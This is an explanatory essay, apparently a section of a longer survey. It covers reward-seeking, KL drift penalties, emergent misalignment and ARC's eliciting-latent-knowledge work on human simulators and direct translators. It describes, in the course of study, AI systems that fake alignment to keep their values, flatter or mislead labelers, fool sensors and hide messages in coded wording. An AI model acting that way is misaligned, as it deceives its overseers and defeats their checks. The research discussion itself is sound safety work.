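If following the ratings earns one extra point on 2% of prompts, Δ is 0.02 and the lead disappears after about 230 rounds. If ratings and values never conflict, Δ is zero and the lead lasts indefinitely. So the order of learning should matter most when the two concepts earn equal reward, or when training stops early.

Some language models seem to behave like such a mixture. In *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, researchers fine-tuned a model to approximate several policies, or ways of behaving, and then applied reinforcement learning, which selected the policies that earned the most reward on the training tasks. This fits Wentworth's answer, but because the researchers put those policies into the model deliberately, it doesn't show that ordinary models contain a policy of chasing ratings.

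Tyre described one other way that values learned early in training could last. An AI that already cared about not hurting people, and understood its training, might give raters what they wanted so that training would not change its values. He admitted that he had talked himself into a bizarre scenario. Such an AI would also be hard to tell apart from one that was hiding bad values in the same way.

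### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued since 2022 that people draw the wrong conclusion from the fact that training favors high reward. In the usual reinforcement learning methods, reward is a number that sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces the computations that led to an action. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an AI as it puts trash in a bin. The AI is recognizing trash and reaching for it when the reward comes, so training strengthens the computations behind those two steps.

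Suppose the AI later works out that the button causes the reward. Training has never strengthened any tendency to act on thoughts about the button. Pressing it would also train the AI to press buttons and neglect trash. If the AI has come to care about clearing trash, it has a reason not to press the button, much as a person may avoid an addictive drug knowing what it would do to them.

Turner also thinks the argument from selection proves too much. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favors reaching the goal, reaching red things and getting reward. Turner also points to evolution, which Yudkowsky uses to support a gloomier conclusion. The theorems showing that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward assume far more exploration than real systems carry out, and an algorithm can't reinforce behavior that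 the model never tries.

This seriously weakens the inference from "chasing ratings would earn more" to "training produces a model that chases ratings". The extra reward in the toy model above has no effect unless the model being trained sometimes acts on thoughts about ratings. A robot trained from scratch has no such thoughts, but a pretrained language model might, because it has read about reward, raters and flattery. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had not appreciated this in 2022. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that standard training won't spontaneously produce a model that reliably prefers reward to completing its task. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern disagrees more strongly and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement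 learning algorithms.

Turner's argument gives only limited reason to expect training to produce human values. If a confident tone misleads labelers, training strengthens the habit of sounding confident, whether or not the model ever thinks about labelers. Turner calls this specification gaming and distinguishes it from seeking reward for its own sake. The model could end up aiming at neither human values nor approval, with a mix of good habits and habits that exploit labelers.

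### Does staying close to the pretrained model help?

Developers usually include a drift penalty like InstructGPT's, which uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that grows as the new model gives answers the old one would have been unlikely to give. In 2024, Davis and Wentworth disagreed about how much this protects people. They wrote partly as fictional characters, one hopeful and one gloomy, so some lines may be more extreme than their own views.

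Davis contrasted language models with the robot hand that hovered between the ball and the camera. The hand learned everything from ratings, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from text. Reinforcement learning only adjusts the model, and the penalty keeps the adjustment small. Davis expected some flattery, but a model that began threatening or bribing its labelers would have moved a long way from where it started. He thought it significant that GPT-4 could describe such strategies without using them.

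Wentworth replied that nobody had shown mathematically how a small divergence protects anything people care about. He thought pretraining would make labelers easier to exploit, because internet text is full of information about the mistakes people make. A labeler knows that the AI can't carry out threats or bribes. He recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which people tried to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. As he remembered it, only two succeeded. One paid a dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over.

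The mathematics of the penalty supports part of each position. When the algorithm fully maximizes reward minus the penalty, the probability of an answer is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is again the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. An answer that scores one point more than the alternatives therefore has its odds multiplied by e^(1/β).

| Weight of the penalty (β) | A confident falsehood that starts at 2% | A bizarre trick that starts at one in a billion |
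|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 in a billion |
| 0.25 | 53% | 55 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 22 in a million |

The penalty protects well against behavior that the starting model would almost never produce. It protects much less against ordinary human faults that are common in the text the model learned from, such as bluffing. A commenter in the same exchange pointed out that even threats and promises are not especially rare on the internet.

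Davis also cited evidence from Stiennon and colleagues, who had varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model in their work on summaries. As they weakened the penalty, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more and more, but people's actual preference for them rose at first and then fell. Some of the summaries produced under the weakest penalties contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". To Davis, this showed that a small move away from the starting model helps, that a large one hurts, and that researchers can observe this while the models are still too weak to be dangerous.

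Wentworth objected that the curve relies on human ratings to measure quality, so it can show where the reward model departs from the labelers but not where the labelers are wrong. If most labelers share a false belief, or nobody has time to check citations, a model that exploits this will seem to improve. He therefore approved of the design of weak-to-strong experiments, where a weak model provides the labels and researchers know the right answers.

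A reader complained that the two were arguing about the direction of the effect when they needed to know its size. Davis can accept that pretraining makes exploitation easier, and has to deny only that it makes it overwhelmingly easier. That seems right, and the size probably differs from one labeling mistake to another. The curve is reassuring about "pls halp" but provides very little evidence about a well-written falsehood.

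### What light fine-tuning selects

Fine-tuning experiments give more direct evidence of what happens when two concepts fit the same data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, which *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* summarizes as the finding that training a model to do something bad on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave broadly. The concepts "write insecure code" and "be bad" fit the data equally well, and the model often moved toward "be bad". Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in models with only half a billion parameters, and also by training a single very small add-on to a model's parameters.

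Models can learn the narrow behavior, but it takes extra effort. In the follow-up post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, researchers trained models to give bad medical advice while adding a KL penalty that kept their behavior on other subjects normal. The later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient than the narrow one.

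A reader of the 2025 post suggested that a model may learn to be bad everywhere because giving bad advice only on medical questions requires detecting which questions are medical. Whenever the model misses one, it gives the training answer a very low probability and receives a large penalty. A model that is bad everywhere never makes this mistake. Another reader thought a change of personality might be easier to learn than a rule with a condition in it.

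A preference for broad concepts modestly favors human values. "Prefer the true summary" may be easier to learn than "prefer the true summary, except when the notice is long and the false summary is crisp," because the second rule has a condition. But "tell people what they want to hear" has no condition either. It is as broad as honesty, and it describes a personality that appears often in pretraining data. The preference for broad concepts therefore counts against a detailed model of one group of labelers much more than against human approval.

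The medical data also contained nothing that penalized being bad in general, so both concepts fit it equally well, and inductive bias could determine which one the model learned. With human feedback, predictable labeling mistakes would make the labeler's predicted judgment fit the data better than human values. That advantage grows with the number of labels, while the advantage of being easy to learn does not.

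Developers also cannot assume that they will guess which broad concept a small dataset brings out. In an experiment quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, researchers trained a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century on unrelated subjects, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Experts surveyed before the original emergent misalignment result was published had also failed to predict that result.

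## How does the human simulator raise the same problem about facts?

Training can miss a plain fact as well as something vague and disputed like human values. For example, a model can learn whether the labeler would judge that a diamond is still in a room, instead of whether it is actually there. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They wanted to train an AI to report what it knows, including things its human supervisors can't see, and called this task eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

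### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI does. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes recent footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure chooses the actions whose predicted video scores best. This is close to RLHF, with predicted videos in place of written answers.

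Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a robber. Another might let the robber take the diamond while a screen shows the camera a picture of it. Both look perfect on video, so both get the same high score. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, because it could turn into an endless contest with an AI that searches for plans to fool each new sensor.

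The predictor seems to have the information the owner lacks. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, it has to account for the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra output computed from the predictor's internal calculations that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the reporter is honest, the owner can reject a bad plan without understanding how the trick works.

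The obvious way to train a reporter is on scenes where people are sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering is easy to spot. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer these easy questions correctly will also be honest about tricks people can't detect.

### Two ways to compute an answer

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which ones depend on which, and probabilities for each variable given the ones it depends on. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's net is coarser and might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

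A direct translator uses everything the predictor has computed. It finds the points in space where the predictor places the diamond, checks which of the human's options they fall under, and answers accordingly. A human simulator uses only the opening footage, the actions and the predicted later footage to work out what a person who saw all this would conclude.

Christiano had written a version of the two methods as formulas in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*:

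intended answer = Answer( q, c( P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω) ) )

human answer = Answer( q, P(s | O(s) = ω) )

Here q is the question and ω is the footage. A possible history of the world is s in the human's terms and s′ in the AI's. P and P′ are the probabilities that the human and the AI assign to these histories, and O and O′ map each history to the footage it would produce. The function c translates the AI's description of the world into the human's. The first formula applies the AI's understanding to the footage and then translates the result with c. The second applies the human's understanding, so it doesn't need c.

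Suppose a person thinks, before watching, that there is a 10% chance the robber will take the diamond, and that the camera would miss 1% of thefts. If the footage shows the diamond in place, the person should conclude that

P(diamond in room | footage) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 99.9%.

The predictor has inferred that these actions help the robber put up a screen, and it assigns only a 2% chance to the diamond still being there. The direct translator reports 2%, while the human simulator reports 99.9%.

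| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | yes | yes |
| The robber carries the diamond out in full view | no | no |
| A screen hides the theft, then visibly rips | no | no |
| A perfect screen hides the theft | no | yes |

The training data include only scenes like the first three, where people can tell what happened, so the two reporters get the same loss. They give different answers only in the last case, which is the one the owner needed help with. As the screen gets better, the human simulator's answer switches from "no" to "yes", although the diamond is gone in both cases.

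Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets. They use the Bayes net as a test case because they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, and they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. Their argument therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is. They say only that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find".

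### Mistakes and ties

People produce the reporter's training answers by watching footage, and the human simulator copies this process. If a trick fools someone into giving a wrong answer, the human simulator gives the same wrong answer, while training penalizes the direct translator for giving the right one. Christiano and colleagues write that learning the direct translator therefore requires, in some sense, "zero systematic error".

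Even harmless habits of wording can count as errors. A reader of another of Christiano's 2021 posts, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, pointed out that a question usually has many correct answers in different words. A model that has to match a person's exact words needs to understand how that person thinks, even if everything the person says is true. Christiano agreed that developers would need a clever way to handle this, such as penalizing an answer only if it is clearly worse than another.

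Nevertheless, Christiano and colleagues treat mistakes as the lesser problem. Even with perfect data, the two reporters would tie, and inductive bias would have to decide between them. They thought developers had many promising ways to remove or tolerate mistakes, but saw no ready way to break the tie. They also expected progress on the tie to help with mistakes, because a training method that favored the direct translator with perfect data would still favor it with a few errors. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, accordingly describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

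Counting bits shows roughly how many errors such a method could tolerate. Suppose the direct translator is 500 bits simpler than the human simulator, so it wins when the data are perfect. Each mistake that the human simulator predicts reduces this lead. With 10,000 labels, about 56 mistakes are enough to cancel it. With a million labels, about 30 are enough, because identifying each mistake among more labels takes more bits. The tolerable error rate therefore falls from about 1 in 180 to about 1 in 33,000. This agrees with Christiano's warning in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, also from 2021, that if developers keep collecting data indefinitely and do nothing about occasional mistakes, they will eventually get a model that predicts human answers, however good its inductive bias.

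Yudkowsky's strawberry article on Arbital puts more weight on mistakes. Christiano and colleagues cite it and say it discusses essentially the same counterexample as theirs. They see the difference as a disagreement about which part of the problem to work on first. They also suggest that by the "best possible" classifier, Yudkowsky may have meant the simplest or most natural one, which would support their own focus on inductive bias.

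Arbital's emphasis seems more apt for human feedback as developers usually collect it. Christiano and colleagues imagine using only questions that people can answer with great confidence, and discuss error rates as low as one in a billion. Ordinary ratings are unlikely to be that accurate. If even one rating in a thousand were a predictable mistake, a million ratings would contain a thousand such mistakes, far more than the margin in the example. The tie matters most to developers who clean up their labels and then assume that the model has learned what they intended.

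### Reusing a model of people

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* discusses Christiano's earlier idea that a model may learn some things accurately that developers can't easily train it to report, because they can't tell whether its reports are true. Developers might reward answers that are correct where they can check and plausible where they can't. But a model could then learn simply to give whichever answer minimizes the loss, a policy Christiano called "BAD".

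The 2021 posts made the worry more specific. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, a model watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. If the model correctly predicts that someone will blackmail her, Christiano wants it to say so when asked. But a model that predicts what people would answer might not report the blackmail if those people would have missed it.

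The honest model and the human simulator need the same detailed picture of the world. The honest model also needs rules for putting that picture into words. The human simulator can take a shortcut, because its picture already includes people, and it only has to find the part that predicts what they will write. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that the picture takes a trillion bits, the rules for honest answers take 10,000, and the shortcut takes 1,000. More data of perfect quality wouldn't make up the 9,000-bit difference, since both models fit every label. These invented figures show how a preference for simplicity could favor the human simulator.

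The ELK report calls this shortcut weight-sharing. The reporter reuses the weights, or network parameters, that the predictor uses to model people. Christiano and colleagues say this reuse seems almost inevitable if developers train the two together. They think Christiano's earlier work and the Arbital article were both written with this case in mind.

Still, Christiano and colleagues focused on a reporter that builds its own model of people. Preventing a reporter from reusing the predictor's model wouldn't stop it from building its own, which could still be simpler than translating honestly. Christiano had explained why in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Copying human reasoning requires a model of how people see the world, but honest translation requires the function c, which could be extremely complicated if the AI's concepts are very different from ours. He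 admitted that this argument didn't feel very solid. He and his colleagues then examined several penalties that might favor the direct translator, and found a possible failure for each.

For language models, weight-sharing looks like the normal case. The SmartVault's predictor has to model people only as far as they affect the footage, whereas a pretrained language model already has most of what it needs to produce human answers. But the language model's training text also describes the world in human concepts, so honest translation could be short too. Christiano and colleagues thought that language models might mostly use human concepts, and that some of their thinking might also be quite alien.

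In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano wrote that he had talked to machine learning researchers about alignment for seven years. His impression was that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some way to make sufficiently smart models report their beliefs honestly. He thought many alignment researchers were very skeptical of the whole project.

### From diamonds to values

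Whether a label concerns a diamond or a summary of a rent notice, a person sees part of the situation, forms a belief and records a judgment.

| What a model could learn to track | The diamond | The rent notice |
|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | whether the diamond is in the vault | whether the summary is good for tenants |
| What people conclude from what they see | whether it looks safe on camera | whether they approve of the summary |
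| What the labeler records | "yes" or "no" | which summary the labeler picks |

The human simulator belongs in the second row, and also in the third if it copies the labeler's slips. The same mistakes and ties can occur in both columns. The difference between the rows matters more the better an AI is at producing convincing appearances.

The analogy weakens in the first row. The diamond is either in the vault or not, and people who knew everything that had happened would agree about it, but people could know everything about the housing association's finances and still disagree about whether it should charge new tenants more. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that people may vary greatly in how well they answer questions about their values. It suggests that asking which option someone prefers in light of a particular argument may work better than asking about their values directly.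 If there is no single concept of human values, as Wentworth thought possible, it is unclear what a direct translator for values would translate.

A predictor also has to track the diamond to predict accurately. Christiano and colleagues say a model plausibly knows a fact if something in its calculations tracks the fact and lowers the model's loss by doing so. The screen in the vault meets this condition, because a predictor that didn't track it would get the footage wrong. A language model also has to track what people value, since this affects what they write. But it is less clear that it needs to track what is good for people when nobody notices, so there might be no hidden knowledge of values to elicit beyond knowledge of what people think.

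The evidence that models have hidden knowledge is better for facts. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which still uses the distinction between direct translators and human simulators, cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right. It also cites work that recovered information about truth from models' internal activity without labels. From these and other results, it concludes that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

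On some philosophical views, what is good is whatever people would approve of after learning the facts and thinking hard enough. If so, simulating people would be the right method for values, since a model might have to predict their conclusions to find out what is good. The mistake would be to simulate a hurried labeler who had seen only the summaries. Whether the diamond is in the vault, by contrast, doesn't depend on what people would conclude from the footage, however carefully they thought about it.

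Solving ELK for facts would still help a great deal with values, because many bad ratings rest on factual mistakes. In the rent example, the labeler could learn from an honest reporter that existing tenants won't pay more in April, and would probably choose the accurate summary. In the robot example, the labeler could learn that the hand was hovering in front of the ball without touching it. People's approval would then depend on what actually happened and would come closer to their values.

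Christiano and colleagues aim only for what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. They say the natural question "How good are the consequences of this action?" is far outside its scope, and they hope to leave such questions to wiser people in the future. They don't expect a reporter to settle whether an AI's atom-by-atom copy of a strawberry is really a strawberry, only to make clear that the copy didn't come from a strawberry plant in the usual way.

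An honest reporter also can't guarantee that people's approval will keep reflecting their values. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips and designs a ten-second ad. Five years after watching it, a person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. They could look back over those years without noticing anything wrong, and narrow elicitation wouldn't reveal the manipulation, because the ad works in a way the person doesn't understand. They now sincerely approve of a world full of paperclips, but would probably have rejected it before seeing the ad.

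## Can a preference for simple, fast or consistent models select the honest answer?

When a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers to every training question, only inductive bias can decide between them. Developers can shape inductive bias by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ · penalty

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. The two reporters do equally well on question-answering, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss, however small λ is. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always be smaller for the direct translator. They tried five main ideas, and for each one they could imagine a predictor that would make it fail.

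### Simple reporters and fast reporters

A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think the world works. A direct translator needs only something like a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, so a penalty on complexity might favor the translator. Developers could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as how many people are in the room. The dictionary would then need only a few entries, but the human simulator would still need most of its model of human thinking.

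But as Christiano had warned, the dictionary could be very long if the predictor's concepts are unlike human ones. It may be easy to find the people in a description of solid objects, but harder in one of molecules, and harder still in one of atoms or fields. Each more detailed description makes the translation longer but leaves the human simulator the same size. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic, but they think existing networks may already be complex enough internally to make the translation long.

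A penalty on computing time might favor the direct translator, because it can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to work everything out again from the footage. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, looking things up could also be slow. Human-style inference may be fast on the training questions, since people can answer them confidently. Extremely hard inferences, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, might be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues still found this idea more hopeful than the previous ones, because someone might design training questions that are hard to work out from the footage but easy to look up.

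### Gliders and the length of a translation

Christiano and colleagues made these arguments more precise with John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor knows these rules and tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid. From these counts they have learned to recognize several kinds of object, including the glider, a five-cell object that moves diagonally.

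Suppose someone asks whether there is a glider at a certain place. The direct translator stores the exact pattern of cells in a glider and adds up the probabilities of all histories in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator converts the predicted histories into counts and computes what a person who saw those counts would believe.

A glider fits into a 3-by-3 square, so nine bits can store its pattern. An object that fills a 1,000-by-1,000 square could take up to a million bits, but a person's rule for recognizing it, such as "this big and moves diagonally", is hardly longer than the rule for a glider. The translator's description grows linearly with the number of cells in an object, while the human simulator's grows more slowly. If all the human rules together took 5,000 bits, a single patternless object of about 71 by 71 cells would make the translator's description longer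 than the human simulator's. Computing time grows in a similar way, because the translator has to check every cell. With large enough objects, penalties on complexity and on time could both favor the human simulator.

The reporter could shorten the translation by storing a few clues and searching for a pattern that fits them. Christiano and colleagues considered this approach for diamonds, which are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. These facts might be enough to identify the right arrangement of quarks. But they also fit "whatever people would call a diamond", so the search would need a restriction that rules out that answer, and Christiano and colleagues did not know whether one exists.

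### Where a reporter gets its information

The predictor computes what happens to the diamond as a step toward computing the final footage. The direct translator can read that earlier result, but the human simulator needs the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing a reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a screen that rips an hour later. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the rip, when a person would find out.

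Sometimes, though, what people will believe is settled before what is true. For example, a careful robber might rig the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and plan to steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it has established that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty on computation time favors reporters that use it.

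Another difference is that a direct translator works with only one predictor. It might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in a predictor that arranged its variables differently. The human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with any predictor that produces footage in the same form. Developers could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors. The penalty also has a principled justification, since a direct translator contains information about its predictor, and the same parameters could help to describe both.

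A human simulator could avoid this penalty by memorizing its own predictor. Before each answer, it would make a few spot checks and give a nonsense answer if anything had changed. Memorizing is easy if the predictor is simple to describe. For example, a Game of Life predictor can track an enormous number of cells with three short rules. But a real predictor would also need a description of how its world starts out, including everything it knows about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would make the penalty work, but did not consider the question completely settled.

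### A correlation that gives the simulator away

The last idea was to compare a reporter's answers across many scenes. A human simulator tries to be convincing about each scene separately, so its stories may not fit together, like those of two suspects whom the police question in different rooms. (Some probes for truth inside language models use a simpler check, between a statement and its negation.)

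In Christiano and colleagues' example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault's AI stops the theft. The AI has a 1% chance of stopping it and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that all seems well. Some of its action sequences have an innocent-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, which can corrupt nearby memory and affect the camera. The predictor models this mechanism and gives tampering a 49% chance when the feature is present. People can notice the feature but don't see why it matters, so they still give tampering a 1% chance.

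When the feature is present, the footage will look safe about 50% of the time, though people would expect 2%. A person who sees safe-looking footage has two equally unlikely explanations for it and gives each about 50%. The human simulator copies this reasoning, so over all scenes with the feature it reports

P(tampering) ≈ 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

and, in the same way, a 25% chance that the diamond is safe. It almost never reports both, because either one explains the footage by itself.

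| When the feature is present | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

The 0.5% for the human simulator is Christiano and colleagues' figure, but multiplying their probabilities gives about half that, which slightly widens the gap from 6%. No single answer looks wrong, but together the answers imply that the two events coincide far less often than they should. Developers could penalize this pattern without understanding the memory trick. An honest reporter might also show some negative correlation, for instance if the AI had the resources for only one of the two actions, but the human simulator's would be stronger.

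A more sophisticated human simulator could look for such cases and adjust its answers to hide the correlation. To know which way to adjust them, it has to find out where people's expectations are wrong. A medium-sized model might be enough for this, in which case the simulator wouldn't need to run the huge predictor many times. If the human model has size N, the medium-sized one 2N and the predictor a trillion times N, consulting the medium-sized model takes very little compute compared with translating. The simulator could even overcorrect and appear more consistent than the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues called their general argument against consistency checks far from conclusive, and thought some check might still give honesty a large advantage in computing time.

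### The 2022 prizes

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* explains that each prize-winning proposal had survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then found new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

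One group of proposals, which received honorable mentions, relied on the fact that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. Developers could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state and not only with the footage. But a reporter can use that state as a random seed, a number that determines a computer's seemingly random choices. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, then uses the seed to pick one. Its answers then vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

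The most popular prize-winning idea was to make the reporter useful to another AI. Victoria Krakovna, with Varma and Kumar, proposed a "knowledge bottleneck". The part of the model that predicts the rest of the video can learn about the situation only by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. If a hidden screen is about to rip, a direct translator would mention it, but a human simulator would report that all is well, and the prediction would be wrong. So honesty would lower the prediction loss even in scenes that people can't judge.

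The two parts could get around the bottleneck by developing a private code. The reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Krakovna and her coauthors suggested penalizing long or unpredictable answers, and questions that don't sound human. One of them later agreed that these penalties deal only with simple codes. In ARC's harder counterexample, the reporter tells a story consistent with the footage and encodes its message in details the footage leaves open. ARC's extreme example was events on the dark side of the moon, but the footage can also leave open whether anyone has tampered with the camera. ARC wasn't sure such a code would always be practical, and counted its practicality as an extra pessimistic assumption.

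Three other prize-winning ideas failed in different ways:

| Proposal | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | If the robber raises the screen slightly faster each time, the human simulator's answer flips as soon as the camera misses it | A predictor might store facts as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change with a large effect |
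| Compress the predictor's state until nobody can reconstruct the footage from it | The human simulator needs the footage | The compression step can simulate a person itself and keep only the conclusions |
| Change one fact inside the predictor and check that the other answers change sensibly | The direct translator reads the facts that the predictor uses | A reporter can treat the change as a coded instruction and make up answers to suit it |

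Another winning proposal resembled a hope many machine learning researchers share, that a model which learns honesty early will stay honest. Developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more advanced than the last, and require each reporter to be a small modification of the previous one. The direct translator might be the simplest reporter for the first predictor, and updating it might always be easier than replacing it. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that develops a second way of thinking alongside the first, such as reasoning about gliders as well as cells. The existing translator doesn't cover the new concepts. If translating them is complicated, the smallest modification is to simulate people wherever the new way of thinking is involved and keep translating directly elsewhere.

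### From penalties to explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved away from penalties. In 2024, its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in the ELK report as ones "we are no longer pursuing". ARC kept the idea of asking why a reporter's answers are consistent, which Christiano and colleagues had called vague but were most excited about. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own variables are, whereas a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that a person would believe.

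The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) developed this idea into mechanistic anomaly detection. Normally, the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a diamond is there. But it could also predict this because someone has tampered with the camera. Developers who could trace these causes could flag the tampering without training a reporter to answer questions about diamonds.

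This requires a way of explaining what a network does, which is now the main subject of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account, describes methods that estimate a network's average output from its parameters instead of from a sample of its outputs. Its example is the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 100 of them and finds that 60 do, sampling gives an estimate of 60%, on the assumption that the other billion numbers are similar. ARC's approach starts from 50% for a general reason and adjusts only for the 100 numbers checked, which raises the estimate by about a millionth of a percentage point. This caution is useful when a model might behave well only on the inputs developers test.

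For simple networks with random parameters, ARC can now often make such estimates more efficiently than by sampling. It is still far from explaining a trained language model. According to the same account, mechanistic anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody can yet state it as a precise mathematical conjecture. The writer also suspects that if ARC's tools work at all, developers could use them to train a model either to make the world good or to make the user think the world is good. Even with good explanations, developers would therefore still have to specify which of the two they want, which the writer calls the most neglected part of the agenda.

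Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that the plan rests on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding these explanations is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In *ARC's research agenda*, an outside mathematician judges the mathematics solid and the benefit for safety unclear.

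### Wants and mistakes

The direct translator has a fact to report, but with values, we must first distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation could make this distinction by preferring simple explanations.

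They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R says what the person wants, and the planner p turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases and errors. The resulting behavior is the policy π, so a pair fits the person if p(R) = π. Any reward function fits if the planner is strange enough. Three absurd pairs are especially easy to construct:

| Pair | What the person wants | How the person acts |
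|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | nothing at all | follows π regardless |
| Greedy | to do exactly what π says at each moment | always takes the most rewarding next action |
| Anti-greedy | to avoid doing what π says | always takes the least rewarding next action |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Given any pair that fits, a short extra program can apply p to R and produce π. Another short program can turn π into any of the absurd pairs. Therefore

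K(absurd pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c,

where c is small in any reasonable programming language. A preference for simplicity can't rule these pairs out by more than c.

The same holds if we negate both halves of a sensible pair (p, R). The new pair, (−p, −R), describes a person who wants the opposite of everything they seem to want and is always wrong about how to get it. It predicts the same behavior and is about as simple, but an AI that pursued −R would consistently work against the person.

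Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, but did not prove, that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to state how large each bias is. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behavior is irrational, so the sensible pair includes choices that behavior alone doesn't determine.

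Critics reply that this argument would also count against physics. An absurd physical theory could say that the universe began as an empty void and that its only law is "then everything that happened, happened". That theory would be hardly more complex than the simplest true one, yet scientists still rely on simplicity. Critics add that the sensible pair could be complicated and still be the simplest way to produce a person's behavior. This is a good reply to the unproved part of the argument, but it doesn't help with the minus signs. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* also points out that if two physical theories will always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one people use, whereas the choice between R and −R matters enormously.

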